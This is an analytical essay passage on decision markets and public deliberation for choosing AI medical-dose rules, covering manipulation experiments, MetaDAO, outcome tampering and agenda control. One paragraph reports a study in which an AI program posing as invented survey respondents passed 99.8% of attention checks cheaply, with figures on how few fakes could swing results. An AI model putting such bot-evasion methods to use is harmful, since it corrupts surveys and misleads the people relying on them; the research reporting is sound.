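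The weak point in the argument is the 80%, because Rasmont assumes that approval goes with good times and does not derive this from how people trade. Suppose trading is about to end and everyone can see that 65 is higher than 54. Approval is now almost certain, so traders would learn nothing new about the economy from it, and a contract selling for 65 is worth only 59. Traders can make money by selling until the price falls to 59.

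The price of 54 in the other market is harder to correct. A trader who buys there and lifts the price to 57 only gets a refund, because the statue still wins. To make money, a trader has to lift it past 59, so that the other option wins and the contracts are worth 60 each. A false belief about the rejected option can therefore persist until someone has both the money and the confidence to push the price that far. This is a real defect, though less serious than the one Rasmont claims, which is that futarchy would systematically adopt wasteful policies.

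### When a trader gains by lying

In 2010 Othman and Sandholm proved that the refund causes another problem, even if no news arrives and nobody cares which option wins. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the problem with a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the better forecast.

The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to take part agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays experts for how much they improve on the previous forecast, and only for the option the company chooses. If the expert honestly lowers solar to 1/3, the company picks wind. The expert then earns nothing, because they did not change the wind forecast.

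The expert can do better by also claiming that wind has no chance of profit. The company then picks solar, and the expert collects a reward for correcting the solar forecast. Under the quadratic score, a standard formula for rewarding accurate probabilities, the honest solar forecast has an expected score of 5/9 and the forecast it replaced has 3/9, so the expert expects to gain 2/9. The company ends up with a 1/3 chance of profit when it could have had 2/5. The expert loses nothing by lying about wind, because the company never invests in it. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* makes the general point that what people do in void markets has no financial consequences.

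Othman and Sandholm's theorem shows that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no method of scoring forecasts can guarantee that each participant does best by being honest. It does not show that lying would often be profitable. In the solar example, the expert was the last to forecast. Anyone who came afterwards could have earned a large reward by restoring the wind forecast from zero to 2/5, since the company would then have chosen wind. A fixed closing time, which Hanson recommends as a guard against selection bias, gives participants a reason to compete to forecast last. Averaging prices over several days, as some of his designs do, reduces the advantage of being last.

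The problem is easier with a single adviser. Othman and Sandholm showed that a decision-maker can pay one expert in a way that makes revealing the best option profitable, and Chen and colleagues extended this to a wide range of preferences. A developer could use such a contract with a toxicologist, but would lose the benefit of pooling many people's knowledge.

### Choosing at random on purpose

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), Chen, Kash and colleagues found a fix for markets with many traders. The decision-maker must give every option some chance of being chosen, however bad it looks, then pick one at random according to those chances and divide each trader's gain or loss by the chosen option's probability. Gains and losses are therefore multiplied by 20 if the chosen option had a 5% chance, and by about 1.05 if it had a 95% chance.

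The two-coin market shows why this works. Suppose the organiser flips the coin with the higher price 95% of the time and the other coin 5% of the time. If B turns out to be a heads coin, its price will be higher and the organiser will flip it with probability 0.95. If it is a tails coin, the organiser will flip it with probability 0.05, and buyers will lose 20 times what they paid. The expected profit on a B contract is

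0.59 × 0.95 × (1 − *b*) ÷ 0.95 − 0.41 × 0.05 × 20*b* = 0.59 − *b*.

The break-even price is 0.59, B's true chance of heads, and coin A correctly ranks higher. The rare, large losses exactly offset the bets that the organiser cancels. The same weighting removes experts' reason to lie about wind energy, because they now expect the same reward for improving a forecast whichever option the company is likely to choose.

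Random choice without the weights would hardly help. If the organiser flipped the less favoured coin 5% of the time but settled bets at their normal size, B would trade at about 0.96. Rasmont makes a similar criticism of proposals to randomise a small share of decisions, and it is correct for the unweighted version.

If the answering rule causes 60 more points of harm per million users than the referral rule, a 5% chance of adopting it adds three points on average. Those three points come from the one decision in 20 in which users get the worse rule and all 60 extra points. Officials would also have to adopt that rule after telling everyone it was worse. Chen and colleagues discuss a manager who must sometimes hire the slower of two programmers, and they admit that this is "simply not credible behavior".

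Lowering the chance of a bad choice raises the amount of money at risk. A sponsor who would lose at most $100,000 in an ordinary market could lose $2 million when an option with a 5% chance is chosen, and $10 million at 1%. Traders need more money too, since someone who buys coin B at 0.59 can lose 11.80. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) turns the scheme into contracts that people can trade and describes insurance that moves the sponsor's risk to a third party. This insurance does not help the users who get the worse rule.

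Samin would make the random choices much rarer. In *no futarchy doesn't have this edt flaw*, he proposes cancelling all bets 99.9% of the time and letting the decision-maker use the prices freely in those cases. In the other 0.1% of cases, the decision-maker chooses at random and the bets stand. News about the world cannot affect a random choice, so the prices should reflect what each option would cause.

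Getting anyone to trade is difficult. Someone who puts up $1,000 for a year, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the bet will stand and earn 10%, expects to earn ten cents, while a savings account paying 5% would earn $50. Samin proposes making the rewards a thousand times larger. A $10,000 subsidy for traders would become $10 million, which an insurer could promise for slightly more than $10,000 because it would rarely have to pay, though traders would still have to lock up their own money.

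A reader of the post suggested a better arrangement, in which a sponsor runs 1,000 markets on different questions and announces that exactly one, chosen at random, will count. A trader could then use the same money to back bets in all of them. This could suit an AI company with hundreds of minor settings to choose, since it would have to set only one of them at random. Rasmont still objects that when bets almost never count, someone can cheaply manipulate a price to profit elsewhere, even if the honest traders understand causation perfectly.

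Hanson would reject some proposals at random but not accept any at random, since failing to make a planned change usually does less harm than making an unplanned one. In *Decision Selection Bias* he suggests rejecting 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise accept, which should give a good estimate of what happens without the change. One commenter doubted this and suggested that the bets might have to depend on the random rejection itself. The arithmetic supports this doubt. If a proposal has a 90% chance of winning, it has a 10% chance of an ordinary rejection and a 4.5% chance of a random one, so more than two thirds of its chance of rejection would still come from whatever turned traders against it. Hanson accepts that the method would leave the estimate for adopted proposals open to bias, and he wants laboratory experiments to test the options.

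These schemes work only if the decision-maker agrees to take part. A developer can commit to a random draw, but it can't make a rival or a parliament do so. For elections, Hanson has suggested letting bets stand only if the vote is almost tied, so that chance more or less picks the winner. Traders could bet on an AI bill the same way. Dynomight likes the idea but warns that a close result can have effects of its own. For example, a dose rule that passed by one vote might face years of challenges that a popular one would avoid.

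### What a market adds to a trial

Unlike most governments, an AI company can give different users different rules. It could apply the answering rule to a random half of its users and the referral rule to the rest, and compare the harm in the two groups. Traders could bet on the result for each group. Because both rules would be in use, every bet could be settled, and the company would not need refunds, multipliers or deliberate bad choices for the whole public. Half the users would still get the worse rule during the trial, but nobody would know in advance which half.

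A market could help the company only before such a trial ends, because afterward the company knows the result. Dynomight proposes taking 100 expensive trials that somebody would like to run and opening a market on the result of each. The sponsor would run five of them, chosen at random, and pay the traders who had forecast those results correctly. It would refund the bets on the other 95 and use the prices in those markets to pick ten more trials that look worth running. A developer with 100 possible wordings for a dose rule could do the same. Whether the developer should do so depends on whether traders predict the results better than its own researchers, who can make forecasts at no extra cost.

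A market could also help when a trial would take too long or need too many people, because it would give a forecast on the first day. Suppose, with invented rates, that each year the referral rule leads to 10 overdoses per million users and the answering rule to 13. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance, the company would need about 20 million users under each rule for a year ((1.96 + 0.84)² × (10 + 13) ÷ 3² ≈ 20). It would also have to find out who had overdosed, which chat logs do not reliably show.

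If the company acted on that forecast by moving everyone to the referral rule, the trial would end without a result to settle the bets. It could instead move 90% of its users to that rule and keep trial groups of 5% under each rule for the full year. The company would need 400 million users for each trial group to contain 20 million people.

Even a trial of that size would not show what a law would do. Users whom one company's assistant turns away can ask a competitor's, but if every assistant had to refuse, they might turn to an online forum or ask nobody. A legislature could learn more by introducing the law first in randomly chosen regions, with bets on the overdose rate in each. The law's effect would still be hard to measure, because people in those regions could easily use an assistant from across the border.

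## Whether money or organised groups can swing the result

A company that earns money from an assistant's medical answers has good reason to fight the referral rule. If a decision market chooses the rule, the company can trade to move the prices, interfere with the count of harm used to settle the bets, or influence which proposals reach the market. If members of the public choose, it can fill the vote with its supporters, distort the evidence voters see, or pick the questions. A rival company, a patients' group or a foreign government could try the same things.

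### Why a manipulator might improve the price

Suppose traders in Hanson's design expect the health index to be 62 in ten years if the referral rule becomes law and 58 if it does not. The company wants the law to fail, so it bids the "without" price up to 63. This in effect subsidises better-informed traders, because anyone who knows that 58 is right can sell at 63 and expect to gain five dollars a contract. If finding that out takes $50,000 of research, selling 10,000 contracts would cover it. If the price were only one dollar too high, a trader would have to sell 50,000 contracts to cover the same research.

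Hanson and Oprea (2009) modelled this argument mathematically in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. In their model, a manipulator wants the price to be close to a target that other traders are unsure of. The traders allow for the push they expect on average, so the average target has no effect on the price. If the target is harder to guess, informed traders earn more from correcting the price. More people then pay to become informed, and the price can become more accurate on average than it would be without the manipulator.

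Hanson also points out that even someone as rich as Bill Gates has only a fraction of the money in the wider market, according to *Futarchy and Governance*, a guide from Helius, a company that sells blockchain services. That is reassuring only if other traders bet enough of that money on the question at hand. Kalshi's weekly Covid markets attracted about $8,000 each, and a company with a product at stake could easily outspend everyone else in a market of that size.

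Refunds weaken the argument further. The company can try to sink the law by overpaying for "without" contracts or by selling "with" contracts too cheaply, and the two methods cost it money in opposite cases:

| The company's trade | Law fails, as the company wants | Law passes |
|---|---|---|
| Buys "without" at 63, when it is worth 58 | Loses 5 per contract | Refund |
| Sells "with" at 57, when it is worth 62 | Refund | Loses 5 per contract |

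The second method costs nothing if it works, apart from the use of the money while the market is open. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* calls this "ex-post costless manipulation". It is possible because bets can be voided, which Othman and Sandholm also used in their proof about dishonest experts. A trader who buys the "with" contract at 57 will make five dollars, but only if enough other people also buy and the law passes. If the company looks rich enough to win, the trader expects a refund and has little reason to do the research. Experiments on manipulation have mostly used ordinary prediction markets, where bets normally stand, so they probably make decision markets look safer than they are.

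### What the experiments found

In 2006 Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published a laboratory experiment in which people traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay, and the other half knew the other, so together they had enough information to identify the right one. Some traders also received a bonus that rose with the median price, giving them a reason to push prices up. The other traders knew which way the manipulators would push and allowed for it, and the manipulation had no effect.

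Oprea and colleagues then added observers who watched the market and guessed whether the asset was worth 0 or 100. The manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a target value unrelated to the true one. They tried to move the price, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, suspected that the manipulators in these studies had too little reason to try, because they paid for their own trading losses and each could leave the expensive work to the others. So Deck and colleagues designed an experiment to favour the manipulator. Eight traders started each round with 300 units of money and traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private hint that was right two thirds of the time. If five of the eight hints pointed to 100, somebody who saw them all would value the asset at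 80.

Forecasters watched the trading and invested according to how likely they thought each value was. In 16 of the 20 rounds of one treatment, a manipulator also traded. The manipulator knew the true value, had plenty of money and could ignore trading losses, because their pay depended only on how much the forecasters invested in the wrong answer. Such manipulators could mislead the forecasters and destroy the market's ability to pool information. They mostly affected completed trades, though. Offers to buy and sell that nobody had yet accepted remained informative, so an official who looked at those as well as the price would have been harder to fool.

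Deck and colleagues ran only one session of each treatment, so the result may depend partly on who was trading. The experiment shows that manipulation can work, but not how often. Still, their manipulator is a fair model of an AI company with a large stake in a rule. A company to which the rule is worth $50 million can easily afford to lose $200,000 on contracts.

The largest test took place on Manifold, whose users could convert their play money into donations to charity. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, experimented on 817 markets between December 2023 and April 2024, choosing at random whether to bet and in which direction. Their bets raised the price by five percentage points in about a third of the markets and lowered it by five points in another third. They left the rest alone. They skipped any market where a move of that size would have cost more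 than 200 units of play money, or two dollars.

The bets opened a ten-point gap between the raised and lowered markets. If other traders had corrected the errors, the gap would have closed.

| Time after the bets | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

Markets with more traders recovered faster. In markets with at least the median number of traders, 33% of the gap closed within a week, compared with 17% in the others. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56, only 37% of the gap had closed. When the same question was on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, 47% of the gap closed, compared with 23% otherwise, though this difference could be due to chance.

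Manifold then briefly offered markets in a currency that people could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points in 110 of these, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices recovered somewhat faster, perhaps because the markets were busier, but on every day they measured, prices were still higher in the markets they had raised than in those they had lowered.

### Why the results differ

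Differences in what the other traders knew seem to explain most of the disagreement. In the 2006 experiment, traders had solid private information and knew that some people wanted a high price. On Manifold, nobody knew that two economists were placing random bets, and many traders had little information besides the price. Rasooly and Rozzi's model includes traders who learn from the price. If they move their own estimates part of the way towards it, some come to believe a false price, and part of the error persists. If they rely on the price completely, it never recovers. A second forecast from a site like Metaculus helps because it gives traders a source of information other than the price they are supposed to be correcting.

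The size of the push probably matters too, since a five-point move looks like a reaction to ordinary news, while a forty-point jump would make people suspicious. Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts. They also suspect, though nobody has tested it, that pushes would last longer in markets with far more money, where correcting the price is expensive and traders take a big bet as a sign that the bettor knows something.

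A market on a dose rule would look more like Manifold than like the 2006 laboratory. It would have few traders and no outside forecast, and nobody would have seen a similar rule before. Suppose the company pushes the "with" price down five points from 62 and the "without" price up five from 58. If prices recover as they did on Manifold, 5.6 of those ten points remain after 60 days. The prices are about 59.2 and 60.8, and a law that traders originally favoured by four points fails. Hanson's short trading window would leave even less time for a correction. Publishing a forecast from independent toxicologists beside the market would be a cheap precaution, since it would give traders an outside forecast, as Metaculus did.

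Fear of manipulation can also do damage. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) had people play managers who could use market prices to choose a policy. The managers made too little use of the information in the prices when manipulators were in the market, and even the mere suspicion of manipulation led them to ignore good information and choose worse policies. This is a particular problem for advisory markets. Hanson's binding version avoids it by taking the decision away from the manager, but this also removes a person who might have noticed that something was wrong.

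### The attempt on MetaDAO

MetaDAO is an online organisation run by futarchy. For each proposal, people trade its token, META, in a "pass" market and a "fail" market. At the time of the attempt, a proposal passed if the average "pass" price over ten days was more than 5% above the average "fail" price. Averaging forces a manipulator to hold the price up for days rather than minutes.

In February 2024 Ben Hawkins, who worked for the Solana Foundation but was acting on his own, asked MetaDAO to sell him $50,000 of tokens at about $33 each. The tokens were trading at $50 to $60, so the discount on 1,500 of them was worth roughly $25,000 to $40,000 to him, at the other holders' expense. CoinDesk's *L'obiettivo è aumentare i numeri* (2024) reports that he committed just over $250,000 to pushing up the "pass" price.

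Opponents bought tokens on the ordinary market and sold them in the "pass" market to bring the price down, until they began to run out of money. One of them looked for a richer trader to help. A day before the deadline, the investment firm Pantera Capital made its own offer to buy tokens, at up to $100 each. The ordinary price rose from $85 to more than $1,000 within a day, and Hawkins's proposal failed. Helius reports that his later request for 500 tokens also failed.

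MetaDAO's founder regards the episode as proof that the system works. In his account, reported in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, whenever Hawkins bid twice what the token was worth, somebody sold to him and planned to buy back at a lower price. This only partly fits Hanson's theory, because the software reverses all the trades in the "pass" market when a proposal fails. The people who sold to Hawkins could not keep any profit, and he should have got his money back. The holders who stopped him were protecting the value of tokens they already owned, and few people would have a similar reason to defend a health index.

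Pantera's arrival also makes it hard to know what would have happened without it. Winning was not Hawkins's only goal, since he told CoinDesk that he wanted to draw attention to market-based decisions. The clearest lesson is that an attacker with five times the value of the purchase can exhaust the defenders of a small market, even when they know exactly what the attacker is doing.

The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports that in a later vote, which involved more money, traders rejected a sale of about 1.47 million new tokens to two investment firms at 30% to 40% below the market price. Both proposals were easy to judge because anyone can work out the loss from selling tokens too cheaply. Nobody could work out the effect of a dose rule as confidently, so a false price would be easier to defend.

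### Fake voters and AI respondents

Opening more accounts in a real-money market hides who is trading but gives the trader no extra power, because ten accounts with $100 each can buy only as much as one with $1,000. Play-money sites are more vulnerable if they give tokens to every new account, and the organisers of a futarchy trial at Optimism, a blockchain network, had to remove suspected bots.

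A vote that counts people is a natural target for sybil accounts, which one person runs while posing as many. Polis, for example, ignores anyone who votes fewer than seven times, but a program can cast seven votes in seconds. In the invented vote on the medical assistant, the emergency statement had a group-aware consensus of 0.73, the product of estimated agreement rates of 0.85 in group A and 0.86 in group B. Suppose a company adds 37 fake accounts that reject this statement but otherwise vote like group B. Estimated agreement in group B falls from 43 ÷ 50 to 43 ÷ 87, or 49%, and the consensus score falls to 0.85 × 0.49, about 0.42. Overall support falls only from 86% to 75%.

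The rule that protects small groups thus also lets anyone who can impersonate one veto a statement. Getting a statement passed is harder, because the company would need 62 fake members of group B to raise "Give exact doses to anyone who asks" above the cut-off of 0.723 that the American exercise used. The fakes would outnumber the group's real members, and the software might well put them in a group of their own.

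Organisers used to rely on trick questions and attention checks to catch careless respondents and simple bots. Westwood (2025), a political scientist, showed in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* that AI can now get past them. Westwood built an AI program that answers surveys as an invented person, keeps its answers consistent and writes in a style that suits that person's education. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks for about five cents a survey. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such responses would have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election.

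Those races were close, and a lopsided result is harder to overturn. If 1,000 people split 52 to 48 in favour of the referral rule, 41 fake responses reverse the result, whereas a 70 to 30 split takes 401. Generating those 401 would still cost only about $20 in computing. The main obstacle is getting the fake people into the survey. Recruiting through a survey company, as the American exercise did, stops a crowd of strangers from joining through a link. It does not help if the fakes have already signed up to the company's panel with suitable ages and incomes.

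Choosing people first and then checking that they exist gives better protection. Taiwan did this by drawing 447 volunteers by lot and putting them in small video meetings. Someone could still mobilise real supporters. In a country of 20 million adults, a purely random group of 447 would include, on average, 0.2 of a company's 10,000 loyal supporters. If every supporter volunteers when asked but only one in 20 other people does, the average rises to between four and five. That would noticeably distort the group but fall far short of controlling it, so organised voting is only a small threat to a lottery, though it is a serious one to an open online consultation.

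### Tampering with the outcome

On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Jerusalem. People had staked more than $14 million on a Polymarket question about Iranian strikes. Its rules did not count intercepted missiles, so Fabian's report meant that some of them would lose. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) describes what followed. Strangers asked Fabian to change the story, and somebody circulated a forged screenshot in which he agreed to. Another journalist was offered a share of an acquaintance's winnings if he could persuade Fabian. One man who said he stood to lose $900,000 threatened to spend at least as much to "finish" Fabian, and mentioned Fabian's neighbourhood and family.

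A betting contract pays out according to somebody's report of the result, and that person may be much easier to pressure than a market of thousands of traders. Putting disputed results to a vote would only shift the problem to the voters, because traders could vote on their own bets.

Insiders can profit without interfering with anything. In September 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority, which oversees financial markets in the EU, wrote that prediction markets are "rife with insider trading." Insider trading is a bigger problem for fairness than for forecasting. An engineer who has seen a model fail its dosing tests and sells on that knowledge makes the price more accurate. But other people lose money to the engineer, and they stop trading if they expect to keep losing this way.

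The greater danger comes from insiders who can also change the result. Hanke and Koppl (2026), in *Big Players ravage prediction markets*, contrast hurricanes, which no trader can steer, with interest rates, which central bankers set. They argue that when a powerful person can both bet and act, everyone else spends less effort studying the world and more guessing what that person will do. An AI company is in this position with its own models. It could bet that harm will rise and then delay a safety fix.

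Counts of AI incidents would be especially easy to influence, because much of the evidence is in the developer's own chat logs. A company might record an overdose as "cause unknown", settle with a family on condition that they stay silent, or narrow the definition of a medical answer. People who had bet the other way could file false reports or press a coroner to blame the assistant. Small changes in the count would be enough to swing the result. In the harm score that gives 100 points to each overdose, traders expected 640 points per million users under the answering rule and 580 under the referral rule. Leaving out one overdose per million users would take off 100 points, which is more than the 60-point gap between the rules.

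The company can change the market's choice by tampering with the count of harm, even though officials make that count long after the rule is chosen. It can do this without placing a bet, and even if every trader forecasts honestly, because traders bet on the score that officials will publish and can anticipate the tampering. If they expect the company to hide one overdose per million under the answering rule and none under the referral rule, they will price the answering rule at 540. That beats the referral rule's 580, so the market chooses the answering rule.

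A survey or assembly pays nobody according to the overdose count, so no gambler has a reason to threaten a coroner. The company still has a reason to hide overdoses, since the members will rely on past figures when they judge the rule. An independent count would help under either procedure. Hospitals and poison centres could report cases directly to a statistics office, and the office could audit a random sample of the developer's logs. This would make concealment harder, and because no single report would decide the total, it wouldn't put any one person in Fabian's position.

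### Control of the agenda

Somebody also has to decide which proposals are fit to trade on. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, posted in 2026 on a research forum for Ethereum developers, argues that no design can safely leave this decision to the market if success is measured by a token's price. The post describes several ways to get a bad proposal passed. Each example assumes that the token is normally worth about one dollar and that a proposal needs a "pass" price at least 2% above its "fail" price to be adopted.

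In one example, a proposer asks an organisation for $1 million to do consulting work it does not need. The token is worth 98 cents if the proposal passes, but the proposer has to keep the "pass" price at $1.02, and so overpays by four cents for each token. The scheme is profitable unless other people sell the proposer at least 25 million tokens. If they sell only 10 million, the proposer overpays by $400,000 to get $1 million. Many holders may dislike the proposal and still not sell, because they want to keep their tokens.

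Vague wording can frighten off the people who would correct the price. A proposer asks for $750,000 for a deal with secret terms that is really worth $150,000. A sceptic can sell a million tokens at $1.02 and make $26,000 if the deal is bad. If the secret terms turn out to be good, the same sale loses $60,000. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad expects

0.6 × $26,000 − 0.4 × $60,000 = −$8,400

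and so stays out, although they think the proposal is probably harmful. A rule that let an assistant give doses "with appropriate safeguards" could discourage traders in the same way.

A proposer can also promise useful work and do it only if manipulating the market would cost more. In the post's example, the payment is $300,000 and the work costs $180,000. If few people sell, holding up the price costs $120,000, so the proposer does that and skips the work. The proposer does the work if heavier selling pushes the cost of manipulation above $180,000. An AI company that offered to build a monitoring system in return for a permissive rule would face the same choice, unless the rule made the system compulsory.

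The most worrying method for AI policy is a threat. A supplier asks for a $500,000 grant that is worth $100,000 and says it will withdraw its services if it does not get it. The threat lowers the "fail" price from $1.00 to 96.5 cents. The "pass" price, at 99 cents, now clears the 2% hurdle without any manipulation, and traders are right that paying is better than suffering the damage. A company might also announce that it will leave the country if the referral rule becomes law. If that lowers the health index expected under the law from 62 to 57, Hanson's market will reject the law, because the index expected without it is 58. Legislators and assemblies can give in to threats too, but unlike a market that must choose the higher price, they can also refuse on principle to discourage the next one.

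The post recommends reviewers who reject vague proposals and punish threats. It acknowledges that reviewers could wave through their own bad proposals and block everyone else's. One reader replied that traders would defend themselves. If an organisation pays somebody for nothing once, people expect it to happen again, so the token might fall by 5% to 10% instead of the 1% or 2% that was taken, and the proposal would fail. The post's author answered that each proposal faces the same test, so passing one need not make the next more likely to pass. Many holders would also still prefer to keep their tokens. The reader's argument is reasonable for small thefts, but a threat that does enough immediate damage can still outweigh the fear of future ones.

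Some of these attacks would be weaker in Hanson's design for a nation, where anyone can sell a contract without first owning a token, but the vague proposals and the threats would remain a problem. A government using his system would therefore need a trusted office to screen proposals, and companies would lobby that office.

Organisers of public input have at least as much control. In the American exercise, they wrote the seed statements, moderated the rest and chose the cut-off. An assembly's sponsor usually picks the experts and the question. A company could influence the result without falsifying any votes by asking whether its assistant should answer with or without warnings and leaving out the option of referral.

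Even the order of votes can matter. Suppose an assembly considers three rules for doses, and equal thirds of its members rank them like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | Answer | Emergencies only | Refer |
| Second third | Emergencies only | Refer | Answer |
| Last third | Refer | Answer | Emergencies only |

Suppose the members are choosing between three rules for an assistant: answering, referral and an emergency exception. A third of them might rank the emergency exception last because users would learn to claim emergencies. Overall, two thirds prefer answering to the emergency exception, two thirds prefer the exception to referral, and two thirds prefer referral to answering. A chair who wants the assistant to answer can first hold a vote between the other two rules. The emergency exception wins, then loses to answering.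 A chair who wants referral can first hold a vote between answering and the emergency exception. Answering wins, then loses to referral. Market prices avoid this problem because they put all the options in a single order, but only for options that somebody has opened a market on.

Assemblies can limit a sponsor's power by letting members add options, call their own experts and rank all the proposals at once. It also helps to publish the moderators' decisions, as the organisers of the American exercise did. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has measured how well they work against a sponsor trying to get a particular answer.

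### What a company would have to spend or control

Suppose the referral rule would cost an AI company $50 million. If the company fights the rule by buying "without" contracts at $63 that are worth $58, it loses $5 on each, so it could buy up to 10 million before its losses exceeded the cost of the rule. To sell it that many, opponents would have to stake $37 on each contract, or $370 million in total, and the company would have to put up $630 million. Very few policy questions would attract that much money. If opponents stake $1 million, the company needs about $1.7 million to match them and expects to lose about $135,000. Selling "with" contracts instead would cost the company nothing if it defeated the rule.

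An unprotected online survey is far cheaper to corrupt. The 401 fake responses needed to overturn a 70 to 30 majority cost $20. If the survey checked identities, the company would have to recruit real people, which would cost more and leave witnesses.

In an assembly of 100 that leans 70 to 30 towards referral, the company has to change 21 votes. At $100,000 each, the bribes would come to $2.1 million, which is small compared with the stake, but the company would risk exposure. If each bribed member has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that all 21 keep quiet is 0.95²¹, or about 34%. Persuading members through friendly experts would be legal and much safer, so a company would probably try that first.

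A company that sponsors the procedure can get the answer it wants from honest traders or honest citizens, at no extra cost, if it defines an overdose, holds the logs and writes the options. A legislature could instead have a statistics office count the overdoses and a body that the company does not fund choose the options and experts. The company would then have to influence the market price or the assembly's vote directly, and moving the price in a thinly traded market would cost less than bribing an assembly without being caught.

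## Who takes part and whose views are missing

Only a small share of the people who would live with the referral rule will trade or vote on it. Participation bias is the change in a result that occurs because some people are more likely than others to take part. It matters less for a market because traders only forecast what the rule would do, so they don't need to resemble the public. But the members of an assembly represent everyone who is absent, so the result is wrong if the absent people would have wanted something different.

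Adding participants can make a group's answer to a factual question less accurate, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* shows for online organisations. Suppose three pharmacists decide by majority whether referrals would reduce overdoses, and each independently has an 80% chance of being right. The majority is right about 90% of the time. If two people who are only guessing join the vote, the chance of a correct majority falls to 82%. But if the question is how much an overdose matters compared with a delay in care, there is no right answer, so the newcomers can't make the decision less accurate, and leaving them out means ignoring what they want.

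### Who trades

The most detailed records of who trades come from the Kalshi exchange. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses them to study Kalshi's election markets in the month before the 2024 American election. About 86% of the traders were men, and half were under 30. People aged 60 or over accounted for 2.4% of traders and about 1% of the money. Such a gap would be worrying in a market on medicine doses.

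A tiny group did most of the trading:

| Trades placed | Share of traders | Share of money traded | Return after fees | Share of presidential bets on Trump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% | 27% |
| 2 to 10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% | 56% |
| 11 to 100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% | 59% |
| 101 to 5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% | 68% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% | 64% |

Trading on Polymarket is also concentrated in a few accounts. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari (2026), in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets*, analysed 1.14 billion trades up to August 2026 and found that 1% of wallets, or blockchain accounts, did 79% of the trading. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) separates the two sides of each trade. Among accounts that post offers, the top 1% have an 84% share of the trading, and among accounts that accept offers, the top 1% have a 70%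 share. One person can own several wallets, so trading may be even more concentrated among people than among wallets. A working paper covered by The Jerusalem Post found that about 3% of Polymarket accounts were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer.

Crane and Strumpf found that the money on Kalshi came mostly from places that voted heavily for Harris, yet 60% of it went on Republican positions. This contradicts critics who said in 2024 that the markets favoured Trump because their traders did. People who made ten trades or fewer did bet more on Republicans if they came from more Republican areas, but local politics made no difference among those who made more than 100 trades, who supplied 93% of the money.

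That is good evidence that heavy traders do not simply bet on the side they like. The evidence that they forecast better than anyone else is weaker. Kalshi's average Brier score for the presidential race was 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252 for three models based on polls (lower is better). But this was one election, and any forecaster who gave the winner a higher probability scored better. In 19 Senate races, where each party won some seats, Kalshi and the FiveThirtyEight model nearly tied, at 0.090 and 0.094.

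### Whether wealth buys influence

The obvious objection to deciding by market is that people with more money get more say. In the simple model that Crane and Strumpf use, the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how much each one stakes. Suppose traders with 95% of the money expect the health index to be 62 under the referral rule. The other 5% belongs to patients who know that referrals would leave many people without care, and who correctly expect 56. The price is

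0.95 × 62 + 0.05 × 56 = 61.7.

The market adopts a rule that lowers the index from 58 to 56. The patients would need more than two thirds of the money to stop this.

Hanson replies that rich people get no extra votes on values, and that if they bet without extra knowledge, they lose money to better-informed traders. In an email exchange in August 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for warning about AI, objected that one "wild-eyed millionaire" could wreck the system. Hanson answered, as he does about Bill Gates, that the other traders together have far more money. He also asked how much harm such a millionaire could do under other institutions, a fair question in a country where rich people can pay for campaigns and lobbyists.

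The 2024 election offers a rough test of Hanson's view. One trader, using several accounts, reportedly bet more than $30 million on Trump at Polymarket. In the final month, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 percentage points above Kalshi's. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of that gap came from the bets, and traders who compared the two sites may have pushed up Kalshi's price too. Still, a gap that small supports Hanson. But Polymarket's presidential market handled about $3.6 billion, and a market on a dose rule would be far smaller.

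The people who traded least on Kalshi lost the most, which also seems to support him. But people who traded once had put 73% of their money on Harris and would have made a profit if she had won, so their losses don't show that they were uninformed.

Traders also need time to learn from their losses. Someone who makes thousands of election trades in a month soon learns whether they trade well, but a bet in Hanson's health market settles after ten years, or is refunded if the rule is not adopted. A rich trader with a mistaken theory about patients could therefore influence many rules before running short of money. Prices might move against that trader sooner, but only if other people know better and bet accordingly.

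Jacobs raises a different problem in *Conditional prediction markets will be biased towards the wealthy*. Rich people may know a policy is good and still not bet on it, because a self-interested person would hardly give up a lifelong income for one winning bet. Suppose an investor would lose $50,000 if the referral rule became law, but expects to make $5,000 by buying underpriced "with" contracts. If the purchase makes the law one percentage point more likely to pass, it costs the investor $500 on average, so buying is still worthwhile. At 20 points, the average cost is $10,000 and the investor stays out. Jacobs's objection is therefore strong in a market where a few people can decide the result, but weak in one with many traders.

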